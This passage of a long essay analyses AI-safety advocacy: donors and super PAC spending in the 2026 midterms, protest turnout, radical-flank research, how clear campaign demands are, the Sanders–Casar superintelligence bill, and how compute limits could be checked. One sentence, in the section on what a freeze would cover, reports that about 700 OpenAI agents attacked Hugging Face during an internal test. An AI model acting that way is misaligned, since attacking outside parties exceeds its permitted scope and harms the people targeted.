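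Her critics reply that the two bills had different chances of passing. Health reform passed without any Republican votes because nearly all Democrats wanted it, whereas 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill, many of them from places that depended on coal or heavy industry. The climate blogger Joe Romm argued that she put too little blame on President Obama, who put health first and did little to rescue the climate bill. Unemployment was also close to 10%. And environmental groups did pay for organisers in some important states.

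Skocpol explains convincingly why Republicans never supported the climate bill, but two bills are too few to show that more local groups would have changed the outcome. Those groups might not have won over coal-state Democrats. AI campaigners start with one advantage, because concern about AI is less partisan than concern about climate was in 2009, but they depend on a similar mix of experts, donors and sympathetic companies.

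### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

A few very rich people supply much of the money. The Future of Life Institute reported that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency in 2021 that it valued at about $665 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. These funders also pay for technical research, so their totals overstate what campaigners receive. PauseAI, as described earlier, had spent under $600,000 since 2023.

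Public First's money comes partly from the industry it wants to regulate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, describes Anthropic as the network's main funder and reports that critics suspect the network's policies would help Anthropic's business.

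Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules that override state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by the end of March. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million between them. So four people supplied more than 99% of the money, and the industry's side had no mass membership either.

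### Money claimed, raised and spent

Both networks announced fundraising totals that are hard to match with public records. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the rival network's claim.

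| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed** | Over $140 million | Over $80 million |
| **Raised, according to public records** | $80.8 million across its super PACs | No complete figure, because the parent nonprofit need not name its donors |
| **Spent on the elections** | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |

The $80.8 million figure comes from Citation Needed. It fits the spending, since Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some of the missing $60 million may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit that also keeps its donors private. Some may never have arrived, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed" and Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

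*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a lower total for both sides, counting $79 million of AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Of that, $50.2 million helped Democrats. The networks' own totals probably include state races and other costs. On any of these figures, the groups that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much as their main opponents. But both sides' spending was small compared with the $170.5 million from cryptocurrency groups, or the more than $445 million that NDTV Profit attributes to Elon Musk.

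### What the money bought

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. This comparison is of little use because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Cryptocurrency groups did the same. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

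The races below are more informative. The figures come from Stan; NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026); and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Guardrails Alliance is another group that wants stricter rules.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
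| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| California, House | Guardrails Alliance spent against Jimmy Gomez and gave $300,000 to help his opponent | Gomez lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but came to support state AI rules |

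Leading the Future targeted Bores as a warning to others because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. His side spent nearly twice as much but lost. However, the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and the attack on Bores helped Public First raise money. Public First said it received $20 million in ten days around the end of June.

Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The networks may have had good reason. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that, on average, advertising and canvassing in general elections change almost nobody's choice of candidate. Campaigners have more influence in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party.

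Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But her defeat doesn't show that voters punished AI money, because Democrats did well across the country, including in races where AI committees spent nothing, and several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Public First helped elect two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, though nobody knows whether they would have won without its money.

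AI's critics had a clearer success in local votes. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Money spent on congressional candidates can't explain those results, but the local groups described earlier may, because their neighbours could vote on the measures.

Leading the Future can still block a law more easily than Public First can pass one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry group only has to keep 41 senators opposed, and advertising in a few states might be enough to do that, while campaigners for a law need support in many more states.

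### How many people turn out

The popular side is much smaller, and some of its figures come from the organisers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the London march of February 2026 at about 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, one of the march's organisers, claimed 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. Both numbers could be right, since people came and went. The November march drew hundreds, but reports give no exact count.

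Walkouts, such as the AI protest of 20 October, are harder to count than marches because people can leave from many places. Organisers may have a list of sign-ups, but it doesn't show who walked out.

PauseAI organised the February march jointly with Pull the Plug, a British group founded by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The organisers also cited support from Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated protests against data centres that weekend. Neither Pull the Plug nor Global Action Plan is known for a large membership.

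The people who came had many different complaints. Illustrators told Transformer that AI companies were copying their work and replacing them, and others talked about data centres and water. One speaker, Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple and hardly mentioned AI. But the three people from the November march quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all mentioned extinction or loss of control. Interviews with a few marchers can't show what the whole crowd believed, but the 300 people who came in February clearly did not all support a pause, and a politician who offered artists better copyright protection might satisfy some of them.

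Pull the Plug called another march for 5 December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. People signing up can choose a climate, student, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ or trade union bloc, though the trade union bloc is so far only an option on the form. Unions would bring an organised mass membership, which AI safety groups lack. Those in Britain's Trades Union Congress have more than five million members, with elected officers and branches in most towns.

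### When support looks bought

Astroturf is advocacy that a few backers organise and pay for but that looks like spontaneous public feeling. Leicht thinks that funding an AI safety movement would make genuine concern look like astroturf. He argues that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, rather than for their own votes, and that the sign is worthless if funders recruited the activists.

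Leicht's example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against the proposed ban on state AI laws. Senators believed that the opposition came from ordinary voters, and the ban's supporters had no good answer. If foundations had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, Leicht thinks, the movement's opponents could have traced the phone calls to senators back to those foundations. He adds that Trump administration officials already watch who funds AI safety groups and dismiss advice that they can link to the main donors. Once people expect activism to be paid for, they may also dismiss voters who are acting on their own.

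Opponents already criticise how AI safety advocacy is funded. Transformer reports that Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn people about AI as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". He gave $25 million to Leading the Future, whose affiliate Build American AI hides its donors and, according to Citation Needed, does its own "grassroots" organising. That weakens his credibility on the issue, but Public First's parent organisation also keeps its donors private.

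Defenders of movement-building can reply that most movements had wealthy patrons. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American interest groups in 1980 and found that nearly nine in ten citizens' groups had received outside money when they began. Two rich New York merchants, Arthur and Lewis Tappan, helped pay for the American Anti-Slavery Society, which had well over a thousand local branches by 1838. The Tappans paid for some of the printing, but that did not make the society's petitions fake.

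The Tea Party is a more recent example. Rich donors promoted its protests, but Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson later counted about 1,000 local Tea Party groups, whose members met regularly and voted in primaries. Republican politicians continued to fear these groups even though Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had described the protests in April 2009 as astroturf from some of the wealthiest people in America.

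Since Leicht wrote in September 2025, politicians have gained better evidence that public concern is real. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A foundation could not have produced that result by funding a few organisers. His argument is more convincing when applied to a particular bill. A poll can show that people want rules, but not that they want an independent audit before a company trains its next model. If the only people asking for audits work for groups with the same three funders, a senator may well discount them. Such a group could publish its donors' names, let members elect its leaders, and raise more of its money in small sums.

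### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates. Radicals can make moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or make the whole cause look dangerous.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of the other group varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

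A real protest gave a similar but weaker result. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road for several days. Markus Ostarek, Cathy Rogers and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers couldn't choose who heard about the protest, so something else may have affected both awareness and support.

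Radicals can also do harm. In other experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that blocking roads and damaging property lowered support for the movement that did it. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a survey that was under way when riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016, and found that support for Spain's 15-M protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points after the riots. These findings can all be true if radicals reduce support for themselves and for anyone the public can't tell apart from them, but help groups that look clearly separate.

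Leicht doubts that AI safety groups can look separate from one another, because their shared funders would connect a respectable policy institute with whatever an activist did. Transformer reports that many leading figures share donors and speak at the same conferences, which supports his view that the groups are close. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in March.

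But voters rarely know who funds a think tank, while hostile officials and journalists can find out. Shared funding may therefore damage a group's access in Washington more than its public reputation. In the 2022 experiments, participants knew only that both groups belonged to the same movement. Researchers could test Leicht's claim by repeating the experiments and telling half the participants that one foundation funded both groups.

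Groups can also create distance by giving something up. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, when clips appeared of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and other people in AI safety also condemned it. Many social media users with no connection to the field cheered the attack.

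The experiments on radical flanks don't predict how an attack like this affects moderates, because they described organised groups with a shared strategy, not one person acting alone. Anyone can join a public chat server, so posting there didn't make the suspect a representative of PauseAI, but a hostile reporter could easily present him as one. A union or a party can answer such a claim because it knows who its members are and can expel them. An open chat server doesn't give PauseAI a membership list, so it has less evidence when it says that someone never belonged to it.

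## The lack of a clear demand

AI campaigners have had trouble saying what they want. At the London march in February, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". But PauseAI wanted a treaty, Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, and a musician suggested to Transformer that governments should license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. A government could slow AI down a little without doing any of these things.

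### Five questions a demand should answer

A legible demand is one that an outsider can repeat in a sentence and whose fulfilment people can check. It answers five questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do or stop doing?
3. By when?
4. How would anyone check?
5. What ends the restriction?

In September about 100 people gathered outside Philadelphia's City Hall to ask for a three-year moratorium on building AI data centres, according to International Business Times' *AI Data Center Backlash Grows as Philadelphia Protesters Demand Moratorium*. The mayor and council would have to enact it, and anyone could check compliance by looking for building work.

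A demand like this makes recruiting easier because a supporter can explain it to a neighbour in a minute. Forsberg likewise thought most people avoided campaigns against individual nuclear weapons because of the "technical and quantitative arguments" (quoted in The Nation).

A clear demand also exposes people who agree with it only in public. In the same month that Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause, he set up a new AI company, which reporters discovered within weeks.

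Finally, when a campaign demands a moratorium on data centres, supporters can tell whether they have won. Thirteen of Maryland's 24 counties have adopted one, and Seattle halted construction in June, according to Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'*. But developers can build elsewhere, so meeting a clear demand can do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

### What the main campaigns have asked for

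The table applies the five questions to the best-known demands. Words in quotation marks come from the demands themselves.

| Demand | Who must do what | By when | Means of checking | What ends it | Support or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI labs stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "Immediately" | "Public and verifiable", but no method | At least six months pass | Over 30,000 signatures; no leading developer stopped |
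| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence | No date | None given | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Over 100,000 signatures |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | Governments agree on limits that AI must not cross | End of 2026 | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | No end | Over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at its launch |
| PauseAI's treaty | Governments stop the training of the most capable general-purpose systems | No date | Verification and a standing body | People know how to keep such systems under control | Groups in more than 15 countries |
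| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Developers pause advanced AI; nobody builds superintelligence | Once it becomes law | A new federal department | Pause: the department is staffed and has set rules. Ban: permanent | In committee in both houses |
| "Freeze AI Now", 2026 | Politicians freeze AI development | "Now" | Not in the slogan | Safety measures and public oversight, according to organisers in Boston | 18 partner groups |
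| California's frontier AI law | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | January 2026 | Public documents; penalties sought by the attorney general | No end | In force |

The 2023 letter came closest to answering all five questions, and it failed anyway, so clarity is not enough. Its least precise part was the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", because it didn't define "powerful" and a lab can't be sure before training whether a system will exceed that limit. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez quoted it three years later in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office.

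The superintelligence statement calls for a ban and gives conditions for lifting it, but doesn't specify who should impose it. That probably helped it attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The call for red lines asks governments to act by 31 December and lets them choose the lines. But Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

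Transparency laws are the only demand in the table that campaigners have won, but they are the hardest to turn into a slogan. Leicht says such measures lack the scale or sound to motivate a movement. A compulsory government test might motivate people more. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would ban the deployment of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in federal testing. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day. Campaigners could shorten the demand to "No release without a test", and officials could check whether companies had complied.

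### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he and Casar introduced in late September combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

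Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would cover both superintelligence and systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Which systems the ban covers depends largely on how the law defines these terms, since any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

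The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal on AI, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Vaguer wording in the bill might have hidden this disagreement between people who all fear superintelligence.

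The weakest part of the bill is the condition that ends the pause. A president who disliked the law could staff the department quickly, have it issue loose rules, and end the pause within months. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez used a firmer condition, under which construction could resume only after Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That condition is much easier to check, though it could also make a bad moratorium very hard to remove.

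Both bills will expire with the present Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need. Trump could also veto a bill. The sponsors at least have time to fix the wording.

### Whether useful requests change too fast

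Leicht doubts that a popular movement can ask for the right thing for long. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows which policies would reduce catastrophic risk the most, and the answer changes with the technology. It depends, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on how much of a model's ability comes from its first stage of training.
2. Experts can therefore be useful only if they keep changing their requests.
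3. A movement can't do this, because people join it for a particular goal and see a new one as a betrayal.
4. Leaders can't justify a new goal by pointing to progress, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.
5. The movement will therefore get stuck on an outdated request or drift towards something else.

He gives a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a training threshold of about 10^25 operations as examples of requests that would already be unworkable. He has a point about GPT-4, since people can now run models of roughly that ability on a good desktop computer. A year after he wrote this, Sanders and Casar chose 10^25 as their threshold.

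da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement can't rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one demand. They call the pause an instrument, and say they would back a better one if it appeared. On this view, supporters can keep asking for the same thing while specialists revise the details, much as the nuclear freeze movement kept its slogan.

The nuclear case only partly supports them. The slogan lasted, but members of the House of Representatives, rather than the campaigners' own specialists, controlled the details when they passed a vaguer version of the proposal. Nuclear weapons also changed slowly enough for the original proposal to stay up to date.

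The Sanders–Casar bill is a better test because it concerns AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and OpenAI's president suggested that it might count as artificial general intelligence, so the ban could arguably have covered a product already on sale. By 23 September, the sponsors' definition required AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

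The slogan stayed the same, and few supporters can have noticed the change, but it might decide whether an existing model is legal. So a demand can stay fixed while its details change, and whoever controls the details has a lot of power. The bill would give that power to the new department's secretary, who would adjust the computing threshold every year. A sympathetic secretary could keep the threshold up to date, but a hostile one could raise it until the law covered nobody. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the secretary lower the threshold alone but requiring a vote to raise it.

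Leicht's point about invisible progress is weaker than it looks, because nobody could see the risk of nuclear war fall either, so peace campaigners counted warheads and tests. AI campaigners could count large training runs, or the share of advanced chips open to inspection. These are worse measures than warheads, since developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power, but they would give supporters something to track. Campaigners would also need to choose their measures carefully. Leicht warns that they could celebrate when a company stops releasing its best models, even though the company still uses them internally.

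### What a freeze would have to cover

Forsberg's freeze covered the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. A demand to "freeze AI" would need a similar list, and each item would raise a difficulty.

New training runs are the easiest to define. A law could forbid any run above a certain number of operations. The law would still have to specify what happens to runs already under way when it takes effect, and whether a company may get around the limit by training several smaller models and combining them.

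Companies also keep training a model after the first stage, often by reinforcement learning, which can make it much more capable. If a freeze allowed this, developers could go on improving the models they already had. A ban on all further training, which the Sanders–Casar bill would apparently impose during the pause, would also stop them from training a model to resist a newly discovered attack. An exception for safety fixes could still allow capability gains, because the same training that makes an agent more reliable can also make it more capable.

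Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with well over 10^25 operations and released it in 2024 for anyone to download. Read literally, a ban on modifying such systems would apply to any university or hobbyist with a copy, and no inspector could find them all.

On deployment, the obvious compromise is to leave released models in use and block new ones. The Sanders–Casar bill wouldn't automatically prohibit existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But a freeze that applied only to public release would still let companies run more dangerous systems in private. OpenAI, for example, was running an internal test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in that attack, so a freeze might also need to limit how many copies of a model can work together.

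Chips and data centres are the most visible part of AI development, but a halt to construction would still allow existing data centres to train new models. A halt to training alone would let computing power build up. Suppose companies kept building during a two-year pause on training, and the computing power available for one run grew fourfold each year, which is close to the recent trend for the largest runs. When the pause ended, a developer could immediately start a run 16 times larger than any before it, and researchers would have to deal with two years of growth in one step. A freeze meant to make AI safer should therefore either limit construction as well as training or end gradually.

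### Checking limits on computing power

Inspectors can check large training runs because they need so many chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. These figures show how long a run would take:

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
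|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 8 years | 79 years |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, so power companies and satellites can find it. A site with 1,000 chips uses no more than a large hospital. An inspectorate could enforce a limit of 10^26 operations much more easily than one of 10^25, because the smaller site would take eight years to reach the higher limit, and few people would wait that long for an illegal model. Newer chips are several times faster, which makes both limits harder to enforce.

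After finding the chips, inspectors have to learn what they are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this:

1. Chipmakers report who buys each advanced chip, and inspectors confirm that the chips are where the owners say they are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a small record of the model it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a full account of every large training run.
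4. Inspectors take records from a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the declared training. If a record doesn't match any declared run, the developer has some explaining to do.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip, because a large secret run would leave records on thousands of them. Hundreds of staff may know about a frontier run, and a government could also reward and protect anyone who reported an illegal one.

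The method has gaps. Nobody kept a complete register of the chips already sold, and a country could hide some of them in military sites. Developers can also spread a training run across several smaller buildings. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary service to customers. Companies and governments would also have to trust inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

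A pause may still be possible to verify, but these limits affect what campaigners should ask for. Inspectors have a good chance of catching a new frontier training run, a worse chance of catching further training of an existing model, and almost no chance of catching someone who modifies a downloaded model. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because governments couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty might also start with what countries can check, but campaigners would then need to keep pressing for the rest.

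### One slogan on 20 October

The walkouts on 20 October took place in more than 50 American cities under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Stop the AI Race, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, a union with more than 200,000 members. It mentions extinction along with jobs, stolen work, surveillance and the climate. A technical demand would probably not have brought these groups together.

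People at the walkouts wanted different things. In Boston, organisers asked for a national freeze on AI development until stronger safety measures and public oversight were in place. At the same event, the president of the state's teachers' association called for "educators, not ed-tech. Schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News, 2026). In Colorado, a student organiser interviewed by Denver7 was concerned about cheating, the environment and jobs for computing graduates. The organiser of the Denver walkout wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, and held the rally outside the Public Utilities Commission.

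Different bodies would have to grant these requests. Congress could freeze AI development nationally, Colorado's legislature could restrict data centres, and a school board could take chatbots out of classrooms. If Colorado delayed a few data centres, its politicians could say they had listened to the protesters, and some protesters would agree, but those who came because they feared extinction would have gained nothing.

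A precise demand would prevent this, but it would also put some people off. If the organisers had asked for a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, a teacher worried about screens would have had little reason to come. The nuclear freeze campaign managed to be both precise and broadly appealing, with a slogan that anyone could understand and four pages that explained it. The partners in "Freeze AI Now" could agree on a short text that answers the five questions. Some would probably refuse to sign it, since a group that wants cleaner data centres may have no objection to more capable models.

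Putting off that argument may cause trouble later, as it did in Leicht's own example. He admires how the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different reasons around one policy. They won the referendum in June 2016 without agreeing on what leaving meant. Parliament then rejected the government's withdrawal deal three times, and Britain didn't leave until January 2020. AI campaigners may face the same problem soon, because Lau and colleagues think voters have given the new Congress a mandate to act on AI, but find it unclear what form the action will take. If the campaigners can't say what a freeze covers by the time a committee starts drafting, the companies' lobbyists will readily suggest a definition.
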